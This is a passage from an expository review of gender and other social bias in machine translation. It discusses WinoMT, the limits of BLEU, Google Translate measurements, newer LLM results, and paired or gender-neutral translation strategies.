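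The claim of neglect probably still holds for groups defined by something other than gender, though nobody seems to have repeated Sheng and colleagues' tally. Only 5 of the 133 papers on gender in translation also considered how gender interacts with another social characteristic. One of them combined gender with sexual orientation to test whether systems assume that couples are heterosexual. This figure can't show how many papers are only about race, because a review of papers on gender would miss them. Some newer work looks beyond gender, such as studies of politics in translation and *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), which checks LLM translations for several kinds of bias, including racial bias.

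### Why gender became the standard case

Grammatical gender is visible in a translation, so a computer program can check it. WinoMT, a test by Stanovsky and colleagues, uses sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" is meant to refer to the doctor. The program finds the word for "doctor" in the translation and checks whether it is masculine or feminine. A Spanish translation should use *doctora*, not *doctor*. The test requires no human reference translation or bilingual judge, so researchers can run it on thousands of sentences in many languages.

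Nouns in these languages don't change form according to a person's race or religion, so bias in those respects would usually appear in a translation's tone, its choice between near-synonyms or what it leaves out. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* tries to detect such bias by comparing each machine translation with a human one. One check measures how similar the two are in meaning, and another flags words from a list of bias-related terms that appear in only one of them. Neither result is as clear a sign of bias as a masculine form of *doctor* used for a woman. The second check, for example, can find an insult that the system inserted, but it can also flag a harmless synonym.

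Manna and colleagues point out that scoring a translation as right or wrong against the source can't show whether the model used the context or followed a stereotype. A system that makes every nurse a woman gets full marks on sentences about female nurses. This scoring also fails when the source leaves gender open, so *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across translations, such as always giving a profession the same gender.

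### What BLEU misses

Developers of translation systems have long relied on BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human reference translation. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share of runs of $n$ words, and the output is as long as the reference, then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

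Suppose a 20-word translation is identical to the reference except for one wrong word in the middle, and no word occurs twice. That word spoils one single word, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 triples and four of the 17 runs of four. The score is

$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\cdot\tfrac{17}{19}\cdot\tfrac{15}{18}\cdot\tfrac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 86.$$

The score would be 86 whether the system had written *enfermero* for *enfermera*, turning a female nurse into a man, or had used a good synonym. If the mismatched word came last in the sentence, it would break only one run of each length and the score would be about 95. A BLEU score therefore depends more on where a mismatched word is than on what it means. This fits a test in *MuLER* (2023), which proposes a more detailed way of scoring: sentences that differed only in gender received the equivalent of 80 BLEU points when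 one served as the output and the other as the reference.

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, measured how much gender errors affect BLEU scores for systems that translate TED talks from English speech into Italian and French text. Every test sentence contained at least one word that needed a gender in translation, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", which becomes *nata e cresciuta* in Italian for a woman and *nato e cresciuto* for a man. The researchers made a second copy of the human translations in which every gendered word had the wrong gender. The systems' BLEU scores were only 1.8 to 3.6 points lower against this copy than against the original. Even in this specialised test set, only about 2,000 of 30,000 words carried the relevant gender marking.

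They also compared two versions of the English-to-Italian system, one given a label for the speaker's gender and one not. BLEU was essentially unchanged, at 23.8 with the label and 24.1 without it. But with the label, the system got right 43.0% of the feminine words that women needed when talking about themselves, up from 15.9%.

BLEU can reveal a masculine lean if researchers score the same output against both masculine and feminine reference translations. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) provides both versions in Arabic. One system's output scored 2.5 points higher against the fully masculine version than against the fully feminine one. The gap reached 6.2 points for sentences that mark the gender of both the speaker and the listener. But this method requires a special test set, and researchers have to suspect a problem before they build one.

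BLEU's weakness is well established and helps explain how companies could release biased systems without noticing. It doesn't explain why researchers studied gender so much more than race, since BLEU is equally insensitive to both. Researchers on gender avoided this problem by checking the gendered words directly. *GATE X-E* (2024), a set of test sentences for translation into English, uses exact matches with a reference because BLEU is a poor measure of how much a single wrong word matters.

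### Translators as conduits

Another possible explanation is the belief that a translator only passes on meaning, so any prejudice in a translation must have come from the original. Sheng and colleagues define translation as transforming text between languages "while preserving the meaning", which could encourage this belief, but their definition describes the aim of translation, not what every system achieves.

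Translation scholars have long criticised the idea. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti argues that English-language publishers and readers favour fluent translations that read like originals, which hides how much the translator has decided. The French theorist Antoine Berman went further and described translation as deformation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues start from this view in their study of lost vocabulary.

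There is little evidence that the conduit view held back research on bias. The survey in which Sheng and colleagues give their definition lists 24 studies of biased translation. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues describe the closest thing to evidence, a misconception that gender bias is not a concern between languages with similar grammar. They suspect that people believe this because gender gives human translators no trouble in such language pairs. Italian and German both mark gender, but in an August 2024 test DeepL and Google Translate changed a male dancer in the Italian text to a female dancer in German.

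Their review also found that 50 of the 108 papers on gender bias treated it as a technical or purely linguistic problem, without discussing its social side. That attitude resembles the optimism at Schiebinger's workshop, but researchers who try to fix the bias clearly accept that it can occur.

### Evaluators and languages

Detecting bias that leaves no grammatical mark usually takes a human judge, who in translation should know both languages. Even checking gender can take a lot of work. For *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), people had to produce Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian translations of WinoMT sentences, because the original test has none, and mark whether each had the right gender. When Bentivogli and colleagues had a second linguist independently write the wrong-gender copies for their test, the two versions differed in about 11%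 of cases. Every difference was an oversight, which suggests that even experts looking for gendered endings can easily miss them.

Researchers seldom involve people in measuring bias. Only 24 of the 105 papers that Savoldi, Papi and colleagues reviewed did so, and in 18 of those the people mainly checked the output of models. In the later review, 40 of 133 papers involved people. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues also had 88 people correct translations, and making the text feminine took about twice as long as making it masculine. The cost of bilingual evaluation is a plausible reason for the lack of work on race or religion, but these figures come from research on gender and don't show why researchers avoided other subjects.

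There is better evidence that bias research centres on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted 118 papers from 2024 that studied LLM safety only in English and 35 that didn't. They found the same pattern in the subfields of toxicity and bias. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found that English dominates every category of study it covers. A researcher who works only in English can study bias in stories, chatbots and summaries, but not in translation.

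English also dominates the research on translation. Among the 133 papers on gender, 58 include English and German, 47 English and French, and 46 English and Spanish, while pairs outside the 25 most common appear in only one or two papers each. For *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) searched for work on African and European languages and found 34 papers, but none on Amharic, Somali or Hausa. The 34 include papers on "exposure bias", a technical problem in which a model trained on correct text handles its own mistakes poorly, so fewer than 34 concern social bias.

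The focus on English explains why some languages are missing from the research better than it explains why some social groups are. Many researchers work on English and Spanish, and they could study bias involving race or religion in that pair.

### Bias tests that change in translation

English already has tests for many kinds of bias, and translating them saves researchers from writing new ones. Two widely used tests, StereoSet and BBQ, give a model a short context and check whether it favours an ending that fits a stereotype. Gamboa and colleagues describe many difficulties with adapting such tests for other countries. For example, English tests usually lack questions about caste, which matters in India, and researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality. Pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in a language with one pronoun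 for both, so some researchers use names such as John and Mary instead.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models*, measured how much translation changes a bias test. He used Google Translate to translate 362 English items into seven languages and gave all the versions to ten open LLMs. Each item was scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the model gave the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped endings equal probability. Kumar dropped 37 translated items because their two endings had become identical, mostly where the target language didn't mark gender on the pronoun. Other items remained in the test with mistranslations. The name "Ebony" was translated as the wood, and "African American" sometimes became just "African".

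The average score suggested the most bias in English (0.536) and less in every other language, down to 0.505 in Swahili. But a model's scores on the English items and their translations had a correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the items within English. So the lower scores don't simply reflect a weaker version of the same preferences. Bad translations were not the main reason for the low correlation, which was still only 0.27 for items that an LLM judged fully faithful. The models may have different stereotypes in different languages, or even a faithful translation may change what an item suggests. Kumar's data can't separate these explanations, and he tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

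Researchers who study gender in translation don't need to translate tests of what language models associate with different groups. In WinoMT, the translation system translates English sentences, and a program then only has to identify the gender of one word in each translation. A similar test for race or religion could also start from English sentences, but someone would still have to decide which differences in the translations count as bias.

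## Choices the target language forces when the source is silent

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson gave a reason to doubt the first premise, that the source settles everything the output must say. He argued that any language can express any idea, if necessary with a roundabout phrase, but that languages differ in what they "must convey". In his example, "I hired a worker," a Russian translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian has a different noun for each, even though an English speaker might find the question irrelevant or indiscreet. The translator also needs to know whether the hiring was completed, because the verb form depends on it.

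The Russian version lacks details that English grammar requires, such as the choice between "a worker" and "the worker". Jakobson concluded that repeatedly translating an isolated sentence back and forth could destroy its content, although more context would reduce the loss.

In a forced choice, the target language usually requires information that the source doesn't give, but the translator can sometimes avoid guessing. Jakobson considered translating "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two. The translator can pick one form or write "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is faithful but sounds absurd. So the choice is rarely strictly forced, but avoiding it tends to make the translation clumsy.

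Most forced choices have no social significance, but those about gender and respect do. Bengali has a separate pronoun, *tini*, for people the speaker respects, so a translator from English has to decide how respectfully to refer to a teacher. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found that ChatGPT's Bengali translations appeared to give men more respect than women in the same occupation.

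### Where the missing gender comes from

Suppose a system translates the Hungarian sentence "Ő egy orvos" into English. *Ő* refers to a person of any gender, *egy* means "a" and *orvos* means "doctor". The English sentence starts with its subject, so the system has to assign probabilities to "He", "She" and "They" before it writes "doctor". But it has already processed *orvos*, and if "he" appeared near "doctor" more often than "she" did in its training text, it will probably give "He" a higher probability than "She".

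Other words in the sentence can also affect the choice of pronoun. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, show that Google Translate used "he" for someone who is strong or is organising a conference, and "she" for someone who is beautiful, cooks or works as a babysitter. They also found that the pronoun could change when they capitalised the first letter or left out *egy*, although neither change affects the person's gender.

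A system translating from English into Spanish has to choose a gender for articles and nouns as well as pronouns. One test sentence in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* is "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." The Spanish translation would normally start with *El* or *La*, and neither "mechanic" nor "they" shows which is correct. If the system writes *El*, *mecánico* is very likely to follow, and the result might be "El mecánico llamó para informar a alguien de que había terminado la reparación." The verb *había terminado* has the same form for men and women, and Spanish doesn't need a pronoun before it, so the system has chosen the mechanic's gender with its first word. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found that the article and the noun for the profession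 agreed in gender in 97% to 100% of the translations they checked.

The way someone speaks can affect which gender a system chooses. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, tested sentences in which a narrator says "I think I'm" followed by an adjective. One commercial system made 16% of the Spanish adjectives feminine when no adverb described how the narrator spoke. The share rose to 36% with stereotypically feminine adverbs such as "gently" and fell to 12% with stereotypically masculine ones such as "brusquely".

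### Google Translate in 2018 and 2020

The first large measurements used short sentences about jobs. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into gender-neutral sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Swahili and Chinese. Google Translate's English versions had a male pronoun 58.9% of the time, a female pronoun 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%. The researchers couldn't identify a pronoun in the rest.

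The skew varied by field and language. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 72% of the outputs were male and 4% female, compared with 50% and 23% in healthcare. Translations from Malay were 88% male and 4% female, while those from Hungarian were 58% male and 34% female.

Prates and colleagues considered whether the pronouns reflected who does these jobs. They assumed that a fair system could depart from equal numbers but should not exaggerate the imbalance in the workforce. Women's average share across the occupations was 35.9%, about three times the 11.8% of outputs with female pronouns. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because the outputs include neutral ones. If only "he" and "she" are counted, about 17% of the pronouns were female, still less than half of women's average share.

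There is a further problem with comparing pronouns and workers. Google Translate gave one fixed answer per sentence, so it could never match a job in which 60% of the workers are women. Farkas and Németh therefore compared it with the best that such a system could do. For this job, always writing "she" fails to represent the 40% who are men, which counts as 40 error points. Always writing "he" gets 60 points. If $E_t$ is the system's error and $E_o$ is the lowest possible error, the bias is

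$$B = \frac{E_t - E_o}{E_o},$$

so "he" has a bias of (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5 and "she" has a bias of zero. For statisticians, 73% of whom were women in Hungary, Google Translate wrote "he", giving a bias of (73 − 27)/27, or about 1.7.

In April 2020 they translated sentences with 742 Hungarian job titles into English and compared the pronouns in the translations with Hungarian and US employment figures. They also asked 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed.

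| Reference point | Wrong pronouns overall | "Female" jobs given "he" | "Male" jobs given "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US workforce | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public opinion | 20% | about 50% | 4.5% |

Google Translate made errors in both directions, but it was much more likely to use "he" for a mostly female job than "she" for a mostly male one. Its choices also matched public opinion better than they matched employment figures. This makes sense if a system learns from how people write about jobs, since writers may follow a job's popular image more than its statistics.

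The comparison with an ideal system doesn't count amplification as bias when it comes from always choosing the more likely word. If 60% of the workers in every job were men, a system that wrote "he" every time would have a bias of zero. Google Translate did badly on mostly female jobs even by this lenient standard.

### Newer systems

Google has since replaced the system behind these results, but newer systems still favor masculine forms. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They adapted the WinoMT sentences to Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, creating 1,827 sentences that don't specify the workers' gender. They had the systems translate these into Spanish and French, and compared the gender given to each occupation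 with July 2025 employment figures for the Basque Country.

Every system favoured masculine forms. The excess was largest for housekeepers, whom the systems made masculine, on average, more than 20 times as often as expected from employment figures. The ratio is this large partly because only 3.5% of housekeepers are men. The systems also strongly favoured masculine forms for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, jobs held mostly by women in the Basque Country. Nurses were the only workers whom several systems consistently made feminine, and in Spanish the feminine forms exceeded women's share of the job by only about 18%.

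Murillo and colleagues also checked whether the systems used more feminine forms for jobs with more women. In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the employment figures, a moderate 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. But a system could have a perfect correlation and still use far too many masculine forms in every job. The researchers set the temperature to zero for several of the LLMs, which probably made the skew larger than it would have been with sampling.

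Training a model specifically for translation doesn't reliably remove the preference. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues found that two general models chose masculine forms about 85% of the time when a sentence had no cue to a person's gender. TowerInstruct, a related model trained to follow translation instructions, did so about 75% of the time, which suggested that such training might help.

Their November paper, on four target languages, makes this look less promising. Manna and colleagues found that another translation model, TowerPlus, used masculine forms 89% to 93% of the time when the source had no gender cue, compared with 84% to 87% for the general model it was built on. Yet TowerPlus was the best of the models at changing the gender correctly when the source contained "he" or "she". A model can therefore follow the source well and still strongly favor one gender when the source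 leaves it open, so making systems follow the source more closely wouldn't make the first premise true. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rescigno and colleagues saw the same imbalance in translations into Italian by an LLM and an older system, both of which made people of unspecified gender masculine far more often than feminine.

Murillo and colleagues attribute some of the masculine translations to grammatical convention. Spanish and French conventionally use masculine forms for a person of unknown gender, so *el médico* need not mean that the doctor is a man. However, this convention can't explain why nurses are often feminine, or why Google Translate wrote "he is a doctor" in English. The convention may also cause harm, since masculine generics can lead readers to picture men. Jakobson gives another example of grammar affecting imagination. In a 1915 test in Moscow, Russians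 who personified the days of the week consistently made Monday a man and Wednesday a woman, apparently without realising that they were following the grammatical gender of the words.

A defender of the argument could also point out that forced choices make up a small part of most texts, which limits how often the bias can appear. Their rarity doesn't make each choice more balanced, though, and TowerPlus still chose the masculine form about nine times in ten.

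### Certainty about ambiguous sentences

Instead of looking at a single output, researchers can ask how much a system's possible outputs vary. A well-calibrated system should vary the gender more when the source leaves it open than when the source specifies it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* tests this by drawing 128 random translations of each English sentence and measuring how different they are. The main measure is a version of entropy that takes similarity of meaning into account:

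$$H = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y'}[S(y,y')]\right].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two random translations, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over such translations, and $S$ is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the translations are identical, $S$ is always 1 and $H$ is zero. The more they differ in meaning, the higher $H$ is.

The researchers compared sentences containing "he" or "she" with otherwise identical ones containing "they". Translations should vary more when the gender is ambiguous, but those from OPUS-MT, a family of dedicated translation models, varied less in two of the four target languages. In French, $H$ was 1.79 when the gender was clear and 1.43 when it was ambiguous. In Spanish, the figures were 1.23 and 1.12. The Ukrainian and Russian models varied more on ambiguous sentences, even though they were worse at translating overall.

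The mechanic sentence helps to explain this odd result. When the English sentence contained "he" or "they", all the Spanish translations had a male mechanic. With "she", only 43 of the 128 had a female mechanic. The model's choice of gender was thus less certain when the source specified a woman than when it left the gender open. The researchers sampled the translations, excluding only very unlikely tokens, so the preference for a male mechanic came from the model's probabilities and not from beam search.

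They also tested a debiasing method that changes the model's internal representations to weaken the link between job titles and gender. With this method, the mechanics in the "they" sentence remained male in Spanish but all became female in Ukrainian, which replaced one fixed assumption with the opposite one. The tests used older dedicated translation systems, so they don't show how well today's LLMs handle the same uncertainty.

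### Can an unsettled choice be wrong?

If the Hungarian sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, no one can show from that sentence alone that "He is a doctor" is a mistranslation. Manna and colleagues acknowledge in their March paper that there is "no notion of correctness" for such sentences. Someone could conclude that there is no bias either, since each of the system's choices was permissible.

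But a series of choices can be skewed even when each one is permissible. If a system chose between "he" and "she" by tossing a fair coin, the chance that it would write "he" in all 20 of 20 sentences would be $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A long run of "he" would therefore show that the system was skewed toward "he".

An individual choice can also be false without being a mistranslation. If the sentence refers to a real doctor who is a woman, "he" misdescribes her, though a bilingual reviewer with no further context couldn't object to the translation.

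*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* goes further, arguing that favouring one output for an unresolvably ambiguous input necessarily relies on biases. That is true in the broad sense that the preference must come from somewhere other than the source. But the preference isn't necessarily harmful, since it could come from a convention that readers understand. Deciding whether a skew counts as social bias requires a standard for what an unbiased pattern would look like.

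### Standards for an unbiased pattern

The main candidate standards for choosing pronouns can require very different outputs. Suppose 100 sentences each refer to a different person in the same job. 80 of these people are women and 20 are men, but no sentence specifies gender. Suppose also that the system assigns pronouns at random when a standard requires a mixture.

| Standard | Output | People given the wrong gender, on average |
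|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 "she", 50 "he" | 50 |
| Workforce shares | 80 "she", 20 "he" | 32 |
| One best answer per job | 100 "she" | 20, all of them men |
| Neutral form | 100 "they" | 0 |
| Both versions | 100 pairs | Depends on what the reader chooses |

Equal shares of masculine and feminine forms require no employment data and don't reproduce gender segregation in the labour market, but they lead to the most errors. Farkas and Németh reject this standard because most jobs aren't evenly divided between men and women, so a departure from 50:50 may only reflect society. But it isn't obvious that a translation should reflect the labour market. A sentence about one nurse doesn't describe nurses in general, and a system that refers to most nurses as "she" could make the existing imbalance seem natural.

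Using workforce shares also means choosing a country. Prates and colleagues used US figures for all 12 languages, and Murillo and colleagues used Basque ones. Farkas and Németh got different error rates for the same translations depending on whether they used Hungarian or US figures.

Translating a neutral pronoun as "they" avoids guessing the person's gender, but it can suggest a deliberate choice that the original speaker never made. Ghosh and Caliskan treat "They are a doctor" as the accurate translation of a Bengali sentence with a neutral pronoun, so they count every "he" or "she" as an error. This seems slightly too strict. Bengali speakers use a neutral pronoun because the language has no other kind, while English speakers who write "they" about one person have often decided to avoid "he" and "she", which is why Dawkins and colleagues call this ambiguity "active".

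The disagreement about standards matters more for deciding what a better system should do than for judging the systems tested so far. Their outputs were mostly more masculine than either equal shares or employment figures would justify, and they seldom used neutral forms.

### Showing both versions

Google began to show both feminine and masculine versions of some translations in December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues first posted their paper online. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, explained that the service had previously given only one version even when both were possible, and had inadvertently reproduced existing biases. After the change, the service translated the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google postponed support for non-binary gender.

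The first version of the feature had to recognise that a Turkish sentence was gender-neutral and then produce a translation for each gender (Johnson 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*). This design did not scale well, and Google introduced a second one in 2020 (Johnson 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*).

Google added Hungarian to the feature while Farkas and Németh were preparing their study, but they noticed that it worked only for single sentences translated into English. When they translated whole documents, Google still returned one pronoun per sentence. A similar restriction may explain why Google Translate still produced a male doctor and a female nurse when researchers entered two Finnish sentences together in February 2025.

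The feature's coverage is still limited. According to Google's 2024 help page *Get gendered translations*, users could get both masculine and feminine versions of single words in several languages, but fewer languages had them for short phrases and sentences. In June 2026, Google still warned that the feature did not work with all of Google Translate's options. When Dawkins and colleagues tried the service, it tended to offer both versions in Spanish but only a masculine one in Icelandic, and it never offered a neutral translation.

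Paired translations show that the source is ambiguous, and a user who knows the person's gender can choose the correct version. They are less useful to someone reading about a stranger, because that reader may be unable to tell which version is right. They also become impractical for longer texts. A story with five people of unspecified gender has $2^5 = 32$ combinations of masculine and feminine, so a service would need something like a separate switch for each person. Subtitles and automatically translated web pages usually have room for only one version. A choice between masculine and feminine also excludes non-binary people.

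### Gender-neutral wording

With neutral wording, a system can give the reader a single text without guessing gender. In English it can often use "they", but in Spanish it usually has to rephrase. A neutral version of the mechanic sentence could start with "Desde el taller llamaron" ("They called from the workshop"), but this replaces the mechanic with unnamed people at a workshop. Neutrality can thus conflict with faithfulness, as Jakobson's sentence about the brothers conflicts with natural style.

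Dawkins and colleagues made the task easier by testing adjectives, which often have neutral synonyms. To translate "fit" into Spanish, a system can use *fuerte* ("strong"), which has the same form for men and women, or *en forma* ("in shape"). It can also keep the English word or show both endings, as in *musculos(o/a)*. Icelandic and Czech also have a neuter form, though speakers don't usually use it for people.

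The researchers examined translations from English into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish by 21 systems from a 2024 translation competition, including commercial services and LLMs. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the person's gender was known. A system that could detect when neutral wording was needed should have used more of it when the gender was unknown.

When the person was "I" or "you", the share of neutral translations changed by no more than 3 percentage points in any system or language. Most systems used more masculine forms, but GPT-4's share of feminine forms in Icelandic rose from 41% to 49%.

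Singular "they" increased the share of neutral translations in only five of the 21 systems. Claude 3.5's share in Icelandic rose from 22% to 40%, mainly because it showed two endings. The share rose by about 7 to 8 percentage points for one other system in Icelandic and three in Czech. Singular "they" had no effect in Spanish, although the systems could clearly produce neutral adjectives, since 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral when the gender was known.

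LLMs can do better with the right instructions. Dawkins and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT gave masculine translations in response to a simple request. When asked to consider gender, the models offered a masculine and a feminine version, and they gave neutral ones only after a reminder that gender is not binary. Users who don't know about the problem are unlikely to give such instructions.

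Natural sentences are harder, because several words may have to change. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports on a task that called for inclusive translation from English. On GeNTE, a test built from real text, only 6% of the outputs were fully neutral and 82% were fully gendered. On another test, which called for newly invented neutral endings, 46% of the translations were fully inclusive. But the models often misused these endings, putting 40% of them in words that were already neutral or didn't refer to the people in question.

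If a system uses neutral wording only for people of unspecified gender, it has to recognise those cases, which most of the tested systems failed to do. If it uses neutral wording for everyone, it removes gender information that the source gives. Dawkins and colleagues add that forcing neutrality can make a translation less coherent, so using neutral wording only where needed could leave non-binary people with worse translations than everyone else.

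Neutral grammar doesn't prevent stereotyped word choices either. In the same tests, Dawkins and colleagues saw "thick" translated as "dumb" in masculine contexts and "fat" in feminine ones, while "modest" became "humble" or "covered". A test that checks only grammatical gender will count both translations of a word as neutral if each has the same form for men and women.

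## Stereotypes that override what the source says

If a source doesn't specify a doctor's gender, a masculine translation may still match the doctor's actual gender. Sentences that do specify the gender are a harder test of the second premise, that the system follows the source. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" can't refer to the nurse, because English would then use "herself". It could refer to another woman not mentioned in the sentence, but nearly every reader will take it to mean the doctor, and nothing in the sentence specifies the nurse's gender.

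A faithful Spanish translation therefore needs *la doctora*, but Stanovsky and colleagues give an example of biased output with *el doctor* and *la enfermera*. A translator may guess that the nurse is a woman, but a male doctor contradicts the source. A Spanish reader is unlikely to notice the error because *le*, the pronoun that translates "her" here, is the same for men and women.

As in the mechanic sentence, the system commits to a gender with its first word. The pronoun in the source makes *La* more likely, but the system sometimes chooses *El* because of the male doctors in its training text.

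### The WinoMT test

WinoMT contains 3,888 English sentences of this kind. Each mentions two people by their jobs or roles and uses a pronoun for one of them. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Half of the gendered sentences match the stereotype for the job and half go against it. Stanovsky and colleagues took the sentences from two existing tests of coreference resolution, where people had agreed about the pronouns roughly 95% of the time.

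In 2019 they ran the sentences through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN. The target languages were Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German, although Amazon did not offer Ukrainian. They also tested two academic systems, one for French and one for German.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the job has the right gender in the translation. To show who bears the errors, Stanovsky and colleagues also compared F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

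$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For men, $P$ is the share of the system's masculine forms that refer to men, and $R$ is the share of men who get a masculine form. The gender gap, $\Delta_G$, is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. The stereotype gap, $\Delta_S$, is the F1 score on sentences that match the stereotype minus the score on sentences that go against it.

Two imaginary systems show why it helps to have both gaps. Suppose a system makes everyone masculine, and the test has equal numbers of men and women. Its accuracy is 50%, its gender gap is 67 points and its stereotype gap is zero. A system that follows the stereotype every time also has an accuracy of 50%, but its gender gap is zero and its stereotype gap is 100 points. Real systems did some of each, as these results from 2019 show:

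| System and target language | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| SYSTRAN, Spanish | 45.6% | 46.3 | 15.0 |
| Amazon, Hebrew | 50.5% | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Microsoft's German system had the highest accuracy and did equally well on men and women, but it still did much better when the person fitted the stereotype. Every system did better in such cases, in every language.

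The scoring program counts a translation as wrong when it can't detect a gender, so a system with accuracy below 50% did not necessarily do worse than random guessing. The program also makes mistakes. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with it in 87% of cases on average, and with each other in 90%.

Google Translate later improved and largely stopped favouring men overall on this test, but it became no less dependent on stereotypes. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) ran the same test in Spanish. Google Translate's accuracy was 70.9% and its gender gap had almost closed, at 2.2 points, but its stereotype gap was 24.3 points, slightly larger than in 2019.

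Stanovsky and colleagues also tried to counter one stereotype with another. They added "handsome" before a job title when the person was a man and "pretty" when the person was a woman, as in "The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her". Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian.

In one example, the source sentence was about a janitor who dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". The Spanish translation had a male baker, *el panadero*, followed by *ella*, "she". The system had translated the pronoun correctly but had not used it to determine the baker's gender. When the source was changed to "the pretty baker", the system produced *la panadera bonita*, a woman. "She" had already shown that the baker was a woman, so a system that followed the source wouldn't have needed the adjective.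 Adding adjectives is also impractical, because someone must first work out whom each pronoun refers to.

### Sentences that leave no doubt

One could object that WinoMT partly tests reading comprehension. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", a reader needs to know something about librarians to tell who "she" is. A system that picks the wrong person has misread the sentence, which isn't quite the same as overriding it.

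Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, avoided this problem with sentences such as "My nurse is a good father" and "My sister is a carpenter". They wrote a small grammar that generates about 1.8 million such sentences. They then tested OPUS-MT, mBART-50 and two sizes of M2M-100, all dedicated translation models, on translation from English into 20 languages.

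The larger M2M-100 model did best overall, but it still gave the worker the wrong gender in 20% of its Spanish translations, 26% of its German ones, 28% of its French ones and 43% of its Serbian ones. The share with the right gender ranged from 74% in Portuguese to 44% in Urdu. The remaining translations were inconclusive, mostly because the model had mistranslated the job. Some translations gave the same person two genders. "That nurse is a funny man" became "Esa enfermera es un tipo gracioso", which uses the feminine word for "nurse" and a masculine phrase for "funny guy".

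The scoring checks only gender, so it is if anything lenient. Renduchintala and Williams list "Mi hermana es carpenteria" as a correct translation of "My sister is a carpenter", although the Spanish word is *carpintera*.

Accuracy dropped more for women than for men when their jobs went against the stereotype. In German, the larger M2M-100 model's accuracy was 13 points lower for men in stereotypically female jobs than for men in stereotypically male ones. The corresponding drop for women was 31 points. The drop was larger for women in all 20 languages, though only slightly in Hindi and Urdu.

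The same model also did better on men when the jobs were invented words such as "nurson" and "plumbervist". These words have no history of referring to men or women, so stereotypes about jobs can't fully explain the result, and the model seems to have a general masculine default as well.

Renduchintala and Williams expected systems to choose the right gendered form of a job title more easily when the pronoun comes first, as in "He works as an engineer", because a system that translates from left to right will often have written the pronoun before it reaches the job. They found no noticeable difference between such sentences and ones like "That engineer is my sister", where the job comes first.

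### Same-gender couples

Stereotypes about relationships can override the source too. The Spanish word *su* means both "his" and "her", so a system translating "La abogada besó a su esposa" into English has to choose the pronoun based on *abogada*, which means a female lawyer. The correct translation is "The lawyer kissed her wife", but Google Translate wrote "his wife" in a November 2023 example from Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), *Whose wife is it anyway?*.

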